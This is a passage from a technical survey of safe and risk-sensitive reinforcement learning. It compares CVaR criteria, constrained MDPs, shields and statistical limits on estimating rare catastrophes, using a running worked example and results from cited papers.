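Nested CVaR avoids these difficulties by changing the criterion. It defines the value of an action as the CVaR of the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, taken over the next step only. This is an ordinary recursion, so the agent needs no extra memory and never abandons its plan.

For a permanent catastrophe, nested and static CVaR can give similar values. At α = 1%, the nested criterion multiplies ε by 100 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, "always risky" has a value of 612 under nested CVaR and 596 under static CVaR. With discounting, the horizon at which the safe action becomes optimal falls from 10,001 steps to 101.

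Nested and static CVaR differ sharply when the catastrophe is recoverable. With q = 0.01, an agent in the catastrophe has a 99% chance of staying there at the next step, so the worst 99% of next steps contain no recoveries. Nested CVaR at any level up to 99% therefore treats this catastrophe as permanent. Over 1,000 steps, it still gives "always risky" a value of 612, whereas the static CVaR is about 1,009 and favours the risky policy.

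Ordinary fluctuations cause a similar problem. If an agent wins or loses 1 on a fair coin flip at each of 1,000 steps, the static CVaR of the total at α = 1% is about −84. The nested value is −1,000, because the agent assumes a loss at every step. Muni and colleagues cite earlier findings that nested criteria often produce overly conservative behaviour.

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses nested CVaR in Monte-Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state. Standard versions store only an average return for each action. The paper's two planners, CATSO and PATSO, store an approximate distribution of returns, CATSO on a fixed set of values and PATSO on values that adapt to the data. The paper proves that, apart from rounding errors, the error in the estimated nested value shrinks in inverse proportion to the square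 root of the number of simulations.

The experiments compared the planners with three standard ones on five problems, with 50 repetitions and 200 test runs at each checkpoint. The planners are designed to optimize nested CVaR, but the tests measured static CVaR. The table gives the average number of catastrophes in 200 runs at the end of planning.

| Problem | Standard planners | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
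| Risky treasure | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut beside a cliff | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting game | 21–23 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | 60–62 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Driving route | 2.8–3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

Trinh and colleagues say that both planners consistently improve results in the tail. In the driving problem, however, CATSO did not reduce catastrophes, and any difference between its CVaR and the standard planners' was within the noise.

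In the treasure problem, this caution greatly lowers the expected reward. The safe option gives a reward of 2, while the gamble gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. Leaving aside a hint the agent receives on the way, the gamble's expected reward is 194. At α = 25%, the worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes are all losses, so the planners choose the safe option. They would do the same if the prize were 500 million, since CVaR depends only on that worst quarter.

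### One step or a lifetime

A system that operates continuously may have no natural run over which to total rewards. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead apply CVaR to the cost of a single step drawn at random from the system's long-run operation. They note that this measure is the same whether bad steps are isolated or clustered.

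Two recoverable versions of the worked example illustrate the difference under "always risky". In one, a catastrophe begins with probability one in a million per step and lasts 100 steps on average. In the other, it begins with probability one in 10,000 per step and lasts a single step. Both systems spend about 0.01% of their time in the catastrophe, so the reward on a single step has the same distribution in both.

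| Measure at α = 1% | Rare, long catastrophes | Frequent, short catastrophes | Always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of a single step | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| CVaR of the total over 1,000 steps | 1,009 | 1,085 | 1,000 |

In both systems, the safe policy scores slightly better on the single-step measure, while the risky policy has the better CVaR of the total. As the run gets longer, good and bad spells average out in the total, and its CVaR per step approaches the gain of 1.099, while the single-step measure stays at 0.999. The single-step measure suits an operator who wants few bad hours, for example because each one harms different customers. An owner who cares about the accumulated result, or who could not survive 100 bad hours in a row, needs the CVaR of the total.

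Wang and colleagues' learning algorithm updates a VaR estimate, action values and the policy from one continuous run. They prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy if it comes close enough to that policy late enough in learning. They tested it on a problem in which an operator can keep or replace a machine that wears out through six states. After a million steps, the algorithm had found the best of the 32 possible policies in all 30 runs under each of two cost distributions, while an existing method, RED, had found it in 28 and 29 runs. However, the starting values in these runs already selected the best policy, and both methods found it every time with three other sets of starting values.

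A second test involved charging and discharging a battery, with α = 10%. With a long enough warm-up period, in all 30 runs the program found a policy with the best CVaR. That policy also had the lowest mean cost of all 216 candidates, so a program that minimized mean cost without regard to risk could have passed the test.

### Estimating the far tail

CVaR is hard to estimate from simulated runs when α is small. At α = 0.1%, only 50 of 50,000 runs fall in the tail. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to model floods and market crashes, addresses this by extrapolating from large but less extreme losses.

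The usual procedure picks a threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape k, with a larger k meaning a heavier tail. If s is the fraction of losses above u divided by α, the estimated mean loss in the worst fraction α is

u + σ/(1 − k) × [1 + (s^k − 1)/k].

Suppose 5% of losses exceed 100, with σ = 20 and k = 0.4. The estimated mean loss in the worst 0.1% of cases is then about 448. With k = 0.3 it is about 341, so a modest error in the shape parameter k changes the estimate substantially.

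Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use this estimate to train neural networks. An earlier method changed each policy parameter separately to measure its effect on the estimate, which takes too long for a network with thousands of parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin compute all these effects at once by automatic differentiation, the standard technique for training neural networks. If the Pareto distribution fails statistical tests of fit above every threshold tested, their program uses the ordinary CVaR estimate.

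The main test concerns a trader who has sold a call option, a contract that pays the buyer if a share rises above a set price. The share starts at 100, the set price is 140, and the trader adjusts a hedge on each of 63 days. Occasional jumps in the share price cause the largest losses. The test compares the hedging losses of two networks on two sets of simulated paths. One network was trained with the extreme-value estimate and the other with ordinary CVaR, both at α = 0.1%.

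| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 100,000 general paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, general paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, 3,000 extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths are those on which the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%. The advantage on these paths appeared with both 50,000 and 400,000 training paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the advantage does not imply an equal reduction in risk across all paths.

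Extrapolation also assumes that the worst losses continue the pattern of the moderate ones. Financial losses come in many sizes, so there is a pattern to extend. But in the worked example, every run of "always risky" without a catastrophe totals exactly 1,100, so a sample of such runs contains no moderately bad results from which to infer the catastrophe.

### How rare the test catastrophes are

The main reason to prefer CVaR to VaR is that CVaR accounts for disasters with probability below α. Most of these experiments do not test this advantage, because their bad events are common.

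| Test | Chance of the bad event | Tail level |
|---|---|---|
| Crater grid, Muni and colleagues | 25% per move of going the wrong way | Near 0 to 100% |
| Treasure, Trinh and colleagues | 60% per gamble | 25% |
| Driving route, Trinh and colleagues | 40% per stretch of highway | 5% |
| Cliff shortcut, Trinh and colleagues | 2% per windy cell | 5% |
| Option hedging, Pérez Mendoza and Godin | About 2.5% per run of a price jump | 0.1% |
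| Worked example | 0.1% per run of 1,000 steps | 1% |

The cliff shortcut comes closest to a fair test of CVaR. The standard planners fell in about 4% of runs, just inside the 5% tail, so the falls affected CVaR but would not have affected VaR. But a planner meets the cliff about once in 25 simulated runs, so it easily discovers it. The hedging test reaches further into the tail, but its extreme paths come from a simulator that already includes the jumps at the correct rate.

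The tests therefore show that programs can find policies with a good CVaR when the simulations contain plenty of bad outcomes. Rarer catastrophes would make the estimates much noisier. In 10,000 runs of "always risky" from the worked example, the number Muni and colleagues used for their robot, about ten would contain a catastrophe, and the estimated CVaR at α = 1% would have a standard error of about 184 around the true value of 596. With 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no catastrophe, in which case the estimate is 1,100 and the risky policy looks better at every tail level.

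## Constraints on the probability of catastrophe

A designer who does not want to decide how much weight to give the worst outcomes can leave the reward unchanged and limit the danger directly. This is the usual approach in safe reinforcement learning. Its standard model is the constrained MDP, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

A constrained MDP adds a cost to each state-action pair. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. To limit the probability of a permanent catastrophe, the designer sets the cost of entering it to 1 and all other costs to 0. The agent can enter it only once, so without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of catastrophe.

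### The price of a limit

Suppose the agent in the worked example runs for 1,000 steps, and the designer limits the chance of catastrophe to one in 10,000. Each risky step adds one in a million, so the agent can take about 100 of them. As with CVaR at α = 1%, the best plan is 900 safe steps followed by 100 risky ones, with an expected total of about 1,009.95. "Always risky" has a higher expected total of 1,095, but its chance of catastrophe is ten times the limit.

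A penalty can produce the same plan. Let the agent lose an extra λ on entering the catastrophe. If m steps remain after a risky step, that step is worth about

b − ε(mD + λ).

This turns positive 100 steps before the end if λ is about 99,000. An agent with this penalty and no limit therefore also takes 900 safe steps and then 100 risky ones.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which the expected total rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit by one in a million allows one more risky step and adds 0.099 to the expected total, so λ is about 99,000. The catastrophe loses at most about 10,000 in rewards in this run, but a designer who chooses this limit treats avoiding it as worth about 99,000 in addition to those rewards.

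### Why the best policy may randomise

A penalty cannot always replace a limit. With discounting, a planner can find the best constrained policy with the linear program from the section on Blackwell optimality, in which x_r is the share of discounted time that the agent spends on the risky action. The limit adds one line:

εx_r/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

The discounted number of risky steps is x_r/(1 − γ), and each step has a probability ε of catastrophe. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.00005, x_r can be at most one half. A stationary policy that meets the limit exactly must choose between the two actions at random, with nearly equal probabilities.

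No value of the penalty λ makes this policy the only optimal one. If λ is below 99,010, the agent always takes the risky action, and its discounted cost is 0.0001, twice the limit. If λ is above 99,010, the agent always takes the safe action, and its cost is 0. At exactly 99,010, every mixture of the two is equally good, so the designer still needs the limit to choose among them. Altman proved that a finite constrained MDP has an optimal stationary policy, though it may have to randomise. One constraint is enough to require randomisation here, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate it with several.

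Learning programs usually start without knowing λ, so they raise it when the estimated cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. In this example, the program would swing between "always risky" and "always safe" as λ crossed 99,010. Larger problems have more policies in between, but *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it compared struggled to find a consistently safe policy because their loss functions oscillated near the limit.

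Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids large swings by restricting how far the policy can move in one update. According to Kushwaha and colleagues' survey, the cost after an update exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) × γA/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the permitted size of the update and A is the largest expected change in cost from following the new policy for one step. In the worked example, A is one in a million. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 0.0014, or 28 times the limit. Even "always risky" has a discounted cost of only 0.0001, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

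### What discounting does to a safety limit

Most constrained MDPs discount the cost as well as the reward. For "always risky", the discounted cost of entering the catastrophe is

ε / [1 − γ(1 − ε)].

| Discount factor for the cost | Discounted cost of "always risky" |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99999 | 0.091 |
| 0.999999 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of "always risky" is just under one in 10,000, so the policy satisfies a limit of one in 10,000 even though catastrophe is eventually certain. The discounted cost is the actual probability of catastrophe only if the run actually has a 1% chance of stopping after each step.

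Two policies with the same discounted cost can therefore have very different probabilities of catastrophe. Tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between the risky and safe actions has a discounted cost of 0.00005 and eventually leads to catastrophe with certainty. Taking the risky action for the first 69 steps and the safe action after that has almost exactly the same discounted cost and reward, but its probability of catastrophe is only 0.0069%. The constrained MDP gives a planner no reason to prefer the second policy.

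A discounted limit in effect restricts the rate of harm but lets the total grow over time. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly converts a budget d into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ). For d = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is one in a million, which equals the hazard of the risky action.

Discounting does not cause this problem when the limit on the probability of catastrophe is zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the discounted cost from a state is zero exactly when the policy stays safe forever from there. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar result for the probability of reaching a designated safe region without a violation on the way. For a fixed policy, the discounted and undiscounted versions of this probability are positive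 in the same states. Discounting therefore preserves whether a probability is zero, but it distorts every probability between zero and one.

A designer can avoid the distortion by giving the cost its own discount factor. The definition that *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts from Altman allows this factor to equal 1. If the agent can enter the dangerous region more than once, adding up the entries would overstate the probability. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore adds a flag to the state that changes on the first entry, after which later entries add no cost.

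With an undiscounted limit, however, the best policy may not be stationary. In an endless run, every stationary policy that takes the risky action eventually causes the catastrophe, so the only stationary policy that meets the limit is "always safe". An agent that counts its risky steps can take 100 of them, then stop, and still meet the limit. Altman's result does not cover this case, because the reward and the cost have different discount factors.

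### A limit in every state

A limit on the expected cost from the starting state can also miss danger later in the run. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that expected cumulative cost averages the danger in one state over the whole trajectory. A self-driving car must keep its distance at every moment, because it can collide even when its average cost is low.

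In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) require an undiscounted limit on the probability of failure in every state. The agent picks the best-performing action that meets the limit, or the least unsafe action if none does. They also want a deterministic policy, because people can explain its choices more easily.

These requirements can prevent a learning program from converging. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with four positions in a row, where the left end is failure and the right end is the goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so shorter episodes have a lower total penalty. In the second position, the agent chooses left or right and moves in that direction with probability 0.7. From the third, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the second. The limit on the probability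 of failure is 0.85.

| Behaviour in the second position | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Always right | 0.59 |
| Left once, then always right | 0.82 |
| Always left | 0.89 |

A program that currently goes right estimates the risk of going left at 0.82. This is within the limit and left is faster, so it switches. Once left is its regular choice, the risk is 0.89, which is above the limit, so it switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by recording failed tests and permanently excluding any action that has exceeded the limit. In a follow-up paper, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), they prove that another update rule is stable, but it makes the agent more conservative. They then relax this rule into a less cautious method that is stable on this example but has no general guarantee of stability.

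The worked example contains the same trap, because each risky step on its own is well within a limit of one in 10,000.

### Shields and the risk budget

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if the risk is too high. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield works out the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is above the threshold for that step, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

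Goodall and Belardinelli require the thresholds for all steps to add up to no more than the total limit, so that the shield cannot approve the same small risk forever. They prove that the shielded agent then meets the limit whatever the task policy proposes, provided the backup policy would meet it from the start. They discuss several ways to divide the limit among the steps, and these have very different effects in the worked example with a limit of one in 10,000.

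| Division of the limit | Risky steps that the shield permits in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 |
| Shares that shrink with the square of the step number | 7 |
| A running balance, reduced by the immediate risk of each action | About 100 |

Equal shares give each step one in ten million, which is never enough for a risky step. The shrinking shares also work for endless runs, but they fall below one in a million after the seventh step. A running balance lets the agent use nearly the whole limit, but the shield does not make the agent save its risky steps for the end of the run, when they do the least harm. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly turns a budget for a whole run into a remaining budget that the agent carries from state to state.

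The task policy also has to learn from the shield's interventions, because it may keep proposing blocked actions if their estimated values stay high. Goodall and Belardinelli give each blocked action a value of zero, the lowest possible in their setting because rewards are never negative. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a safety filter can in the long run reach the same task performance as training directly under hard safety constraints.

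### Seeing danger early enough

A shield that looks only a short way ahead can act too late. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. When the car is 45 metres from a wall, a one-second lookahead finds no collision, so the shield lets the car continue. A second later the car is 25 metres away and can no longer stop in time.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that simple lookahead fails in this way because of inertia and delays. The backup controller must take over before the system leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still guarantee safety. Engineers usually compute this set by working backwards from the unsafe states, which requires a model of the system.

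Reachability methods from reinforcement learning give each state a score based on the worst future violation instead of a sum of costs. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022), a score of zero or less for some action means the agent can stay safe forever. If every action has a positive score, a violation is unavoidable under the current policy.

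Miller and colleagues show that switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can rule out harmless uses of the main controller. They instead change the reward so that an ordinary learning program finds the best safe policy. They prove that if the best policy under the changed reward has a non-negative value, it is also safe and optimal under the original reward. In the worked example, a penalty above 99,010 is large enough at γ = 0.99. But the required penalty is close to b/ε, so it rises to about 100 million if ε is one in a billion. A designer who does not know how rare the catastrophe is cannot tell whether a given penalty is sufficient.

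Shields depend on similar knowledge. Goodall and Belardinelli's method has three versions. The first uses a known model, and its shield works from the first step of training. The second estimates the transition probabilities from data. The third learns the risk of each action directly and is guaranteed to meet the limit only after learning has converged.

For the version that estimates a model, Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any excessive risk shows up within H steps. Their guarantee requires a number of visits to each state-action pair that grows like

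(H/e)² × S × ln(AS/p),

where e is the permitted error, S the number of states, A the number of actions and p the chance that the guarantee fails. With H = 1, an error of one in a million and p = 1%, this is about 12 trillion visits in the worked example, apart from a constant factor. That many risky steps would cause about 12 million catastrophes. Fewer visits may be enough in practice, but the agent would then have no guarantee.

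### When no action is safe

If the catastrophe is permanent and there is a background hazard, the probability of catastrophe in an endless run is 1 under every policy, so no policy can meet a limit below 1. The rule of choosing the least unsafe action does not help, because both actions tie on this probability, as they do on gain. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee does not apply either, because it requires a backup policy that meets the limit.

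Limiting the risk over a fixed run breaks the tie. With a background hazard of one in ten million per step, "always safe" has almost exactly a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps. This uses up the limit, leaving no room for a risky step. Over 10,000 steps, even "always safe" exceeds the limit, so the designer must raise the limit or cancel the run.

Lin and colleagues break the tie by measuring how quickly the probability of survival falls, which doesn't require fixing the length of the run. For large n, the probability of remaining in the safe states for n steps shrinks like Λⁿ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to those states. For a background hazard of one in ten million, Λ is 0.9999999 under "always safe" and 0.9999989 under "always risky", so the safe action is better.

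Maximising the logarithm of Λ has the same form as exponential utility, with the logarithm of the one-step survival probability in place of the reward. Lin and colleagues' program learns an emergency controller that maximises survival and, more slowly, a regular controller that minimises average cost. The average cost covers only runs that stay in the safe states, so it does not depend on the size of the loss in a catastrophe.

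### Benchmark results

Researchers often test constrained methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with built-in costs. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, violations include touching or displacing hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* gives the standard cost limit as 25, which would permit 25 collisions in an episode if each collision has a cost of 1. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark without having to avoid any irreversible event.

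*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) presents ORAC, a method that limits the CVaR of the cost. ORAC builds on WCSAC, which can become too cautious to discover a good safe policy. During training, ORAC tries actions that might have high reward and low cost, given the uncertainty in its estimates.

The first test used a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. The limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, which meets a limit on expected cost. But its mean cost in the worst 5% of cases is 20, so a good risk-averse program should learn to take the long route.

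| Chance of a guard | Expected-cost method | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 of 10 training runs | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Both risk-averse methods found the long route less often when the guard was rarer. The tests do not show how the methods would perform if the guard's probability were one in a million.

McCarthy and colleagues set the cost limit at 10 on Safety Gymnasium and evaluated each of ten trained programs for 100 episodes. In one task a robot travels to a goal past fixed obstacles, and in the other it presses buttons among moving obstacles. The table gives the mean cost in the worst half or worst quarter of episodes for programs trained to limit that mean.

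| Task and tail level | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, worst 50% | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Goal, worst 25% | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Buttons, worst 50% | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Buttons, worst 25% | 11.4 | 12.7 |

WCSAC exceeded the limit in three of the four cases and ORAC in one, although most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The method that limits only expected cost did worse on that measure, with mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7. In a third test, on managing a building's energy during power cuts, both risk-averse methods met the limit but earned far less reward than the expected-cost method, which exceeded it. McCarthy and colleagues note that ORAC is designed to be safe after training and does not guarantee safety during training.

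Goodall and Belardinelli measured the probability of a violation itself. They compared the version of their shield that is given the transition probabilities with ProbShield, which is also given them and divides the permitted risk among the possible next states.

| Task | Permitted risk | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0% | 2.2% |
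| Colour bomb | 1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Mini Pacman | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Each method exceeded the permitted risk once, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to sampling error. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four tasks, and they suggest this is because ProbShield's larger set of possible actions makes learning harder.

Limits of 1% to 5% are at least a hundred times looser than one in 10,000. In their main benchmark, Goodall and Belardinelli averaged results over the last 100 episodes of each of ten training runs, or 1,000 episodes in total. A sample of that size would contain no violations about 90% of the time if the true risk were one in 10,000, and about 37% of the time if it were one in 1,000. The sample therefore could not show whether a method had met a limit of one in 10,000.

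### Where the limit comes from

A designer who uses a constraint has to state the acceptable risk openly, and an inspector can compare it with the estimated risk. The equivalent choice of γ or θ is much harder to check. A positive limit also lets the agent take some tiny risks, whereas an agent maximizing gain would refuse them all. If ε were one in ten million, a limit of one in 10,000 would allow the agent to take the risky action for all 1,000 steps.

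But nothing in the constrained MDP justifies a limit of one in 10,000. The multiplier shows how arbitrary a fixed limit can be. In the 1,000-step run, the best constrained plan is 900 safe steps followed by 100 risky ones for every bonus below.

| Bonus per risky step | Implied price of a catastrophe, beyond the lost rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 99,000 |
| 1 | 999,000 |

The harm is the same in all three cases, but the implied penalty differs by a factor of almost a thousand. A designer with a reason to choose one particular penalty could set it directly, and the agent would then take more risk for larger bonuses and less for smaller ones. A fixed limit makes more sense when the people at risk receive none of the bonus, because a larger bonus then gives them no reason to accept more danger.

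A limit on the probability of catastrophe needs a stated time period, as does Buffon's threshold for ignoring small probabilities. A one-in-10,000 risk in each of 1,000 independent runs adds up to a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe.

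## Learning when the catastrophe has not been observed

So far, the planner in the worked example has known ε. In practice, someone has to estimate it, often from a record that contains no catastrophes.

### What clean trials can show

If an agent takes the risky action n times without a catastrophe, ε = 0 fits the record best, but many positive values fit almost as well. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n trials is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore uses 3/n as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature has discussed the rule since 1975, and drug companies use it for side effects that no trial participant suffered. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At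 99%, the upper limit is about 4.6/n.

A cautious planner might take the bonus only if the upper limit on ε is below the discounted threshold. With a permanent catastrophe and no background hazard, this requires about 300 trials without a catastrophe for every step of the effective horizon.

| γ | Clean trials needed | Chance of that many clean trials if ε is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 29,700 | 97% |
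| 0.999 | 300,000 | 74% |
| 0.9999 | 3 million | 5% |
| 0.99999 | 30 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

At γ = 0.9999, the risky action is optimal by a small margin, but the planner would need three million trials without a catastrophe to accept it and has only a 5% chance of getting them. The test guards against accepting a dangerous action but often rejects an acceptable one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports a similar complaint from drug safety, where the rule can assign some unobserved side effects a higher frequency than they really have.

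Under the gain criterion, any positive ε rules out the risky action when the catastrophe is permanent. No number of clean trials is then enough to justify it, because the upper limit on ε never reaches zero. If the catastrophe lasts 100 steps on average, 30,000 clean trials are enough.

An agent that ran all three million trials itself, one per step, would need 300 effective horizons at γ = 0.9999, so the answer would come too late to matter. A thousand identical machines could run 3,000 trials each, but if ε is one in a million, they would suffer three catastrophes on average. The trials must also be able to reveal the harm. If a corroded pipe takes ten years to burst, a month of testing will not show the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report that a drug caused no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long.

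A Bayesian planner can act on less data, but only by relying on prior beliefs. If it initially considers every value of ε from 0 to 1 equally likely, its average estimate of ε after n clean trials is about 1/n, and it accepts the bonus at γ = 0.9999 after about one million trials. A prior that puts more weight near zero can cut that number by half or much more. A record with no catastrophes provides little evidence about which prior was right.

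### Small errors and fine distinctions

Bias optimality requires more than an upper limit on ε. When the catastrophe is permanent and there is a background hazard, the choice depends on whether the risky action raises the hazard by more than 1%. An investigator would have to count about 80,000 catastrophes under each action to measure the ratio of two rare hazards to within 1% at 95% confidence.

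A learner whose values are nearly right may still fail to achieve even gain optimality. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can stay where it is and collect a small reward forever, or make a long journey without reward to a place where the reward is much larger. If the distant reward is 100 times as large and γ is 0.99, staying has the higher discounted value when the journey takes more than 458 steps. Near that length, the two plans have almost equal discounted values. Denis proves that for any error tolerance there is a problem of this kind in which a policy within the tolerance of the best discounted value is not gain-optimal, even though the designer has chosen γ correctly.

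Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, a method that guarantees a nearly optimal policy with high probability. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold and a tolerance of 0.05, the agent ended up collecting the small reward in all five runs, after about 26 billion steps each. With γ = 0.85, slightly further above the threshold, and a tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the best policy after about 100 billion steps. But the guarantee did not ensure this second result, because the plans' values differed by only about 0.0025, far less than the tolerance. In the first set, they differed by about 0.0005, also far less than the tolerance. Denis describes the paper as work in progress, and its example concerns a distant prize rather than a disaster.

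The same thing can happen in the worked example. At an effective horizon of 10,101 steps, "always safe" has a discounted value of 10,101 and "always risky" is worth 10 less. A program accurate to 0.1% could return either policy, although "always safe" has a gain of 1 and "always risky" has a gain of −9.

### When a learner can stop

A learner might eventually get the right answer even if it can't be sure of it. Boone and Tuynman call a learning method consistent if the probability that its current recommendation is wrong falls to zero over time. They separately ask when a learner can stop and declare, with a chosen level of confidence, that its recommendation is optimal.

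Consistency is possible even for Blackwell optimality. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, tries actions at random, estimates the MDP from the results, and compares policies by gain, then bias, then the later terms. It treats differences below a tolerance as ties, so that noise in the estimated gains does not eliminate a policy with a better bias. The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 after a million steps when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

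Knowing when to stop is harder. Suppose two policies earn 2 and 2 + θ per step in the long run, and the first also collects a single extra reward of 3 at the start. If θ is exactly zero, the gains tie and the first policy is better on bias. A consistent learner will eventually recommend it, but can never prove that this is correct, because no finite sample can rule out a tiny positive θ, which would make the second policy better.

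Boone and Tuynman show that the learner can stop in finite time exactly when the MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if it passes two tests in every state, using its own gain and bias:

- No action leads on average to states with a higher gain.
- Among the actions that leave the expected gain unchanged, none offers a higher total of immediate reward and expected bias of the next state.

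Every bias-optimal policy passes these tests, and every policy that passes them is gain-optimal. If only one policy passes, it is also the only Blackwell-optimal policy. The stopping condition is therefore the same whether the learner seeks a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy, so asking only for gain optimality does not make certification possible in any additional MDP.

Finite data cannot distinguish an MDP from others sufficiently close to it, so a learner can safely stop only if its recommended policy is optimal in all of them. Boone and Tuynman show that when several policies are Bellman-optimal, arbitrarily small changes to the rewards and transition probabilities can make a different one the only gain-optimal policy.

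They assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. This excludes permanent catastrophes. They make the assumption because a learner has to explore everywhere and, in their view, should not be penalized for getting trapped.

A recoverable catastrophe satisfies the assumption. With q = 0.01, "always risky" is the unique Bellman-optimal policy in the worked example, so a learner can in principle stop. HOPE stops only when the error in the estimated MDP is too small to change the answer. At 95% confidence, this would need more than a quadrillion visits to every state-action pair, including those in the catastrophic state, so HOPE can never stop before the catastrophe has been observed. Boone and Tuynman leave open how far a better stopping rule could reduce the number of visits.

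The theorem does not cover permanent catastrophes, but the argument about nearby MDPs still applies. If the risky action is harmless, there are MDPs arbitrarily close to the true one in which ε is positive and the safe action has the higher gain. A learner can therefore never certify that the risky action is gain-optimal. One catastrophe would prove the action dangerous, but an agent that learns this from its own run can no longer use the information.

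### Planning for the worst plausible model

A planner can use a robust MDP to prepare for the worst model in a range, called the uncertainty set, instead of relying on a single estimate. For example, after a million trials of the risky action without a catastrophe, the range for ε might run from zero to three in a million. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains robust planning as a game against an opponent who chooses the transition probabilities.

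How well the planner can do depends on how freely the opponent can choose. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if the opponent picks the probabilities for each state and action separately. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if such a set is bounded and includes its boundary, some deterministic stationary policy has the highest worst-case gain. This holds even when no single model in the set is the worst.

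A robust problem may have no Blackwell optimal policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct an sa-rectangular problem with two actions whose uncertainty sets have boundaries that cross infinitely often. The actions' worst-case values therefore also cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, and neither action stays optimal. They show that this cannot happen with "definable" sets, a class that covers virtually all those used in practice. Even when no Blackwell optimal policy exists, there is a policy whose worst-case value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is within any chosen tolerance of the best for every γ close enough to 1.

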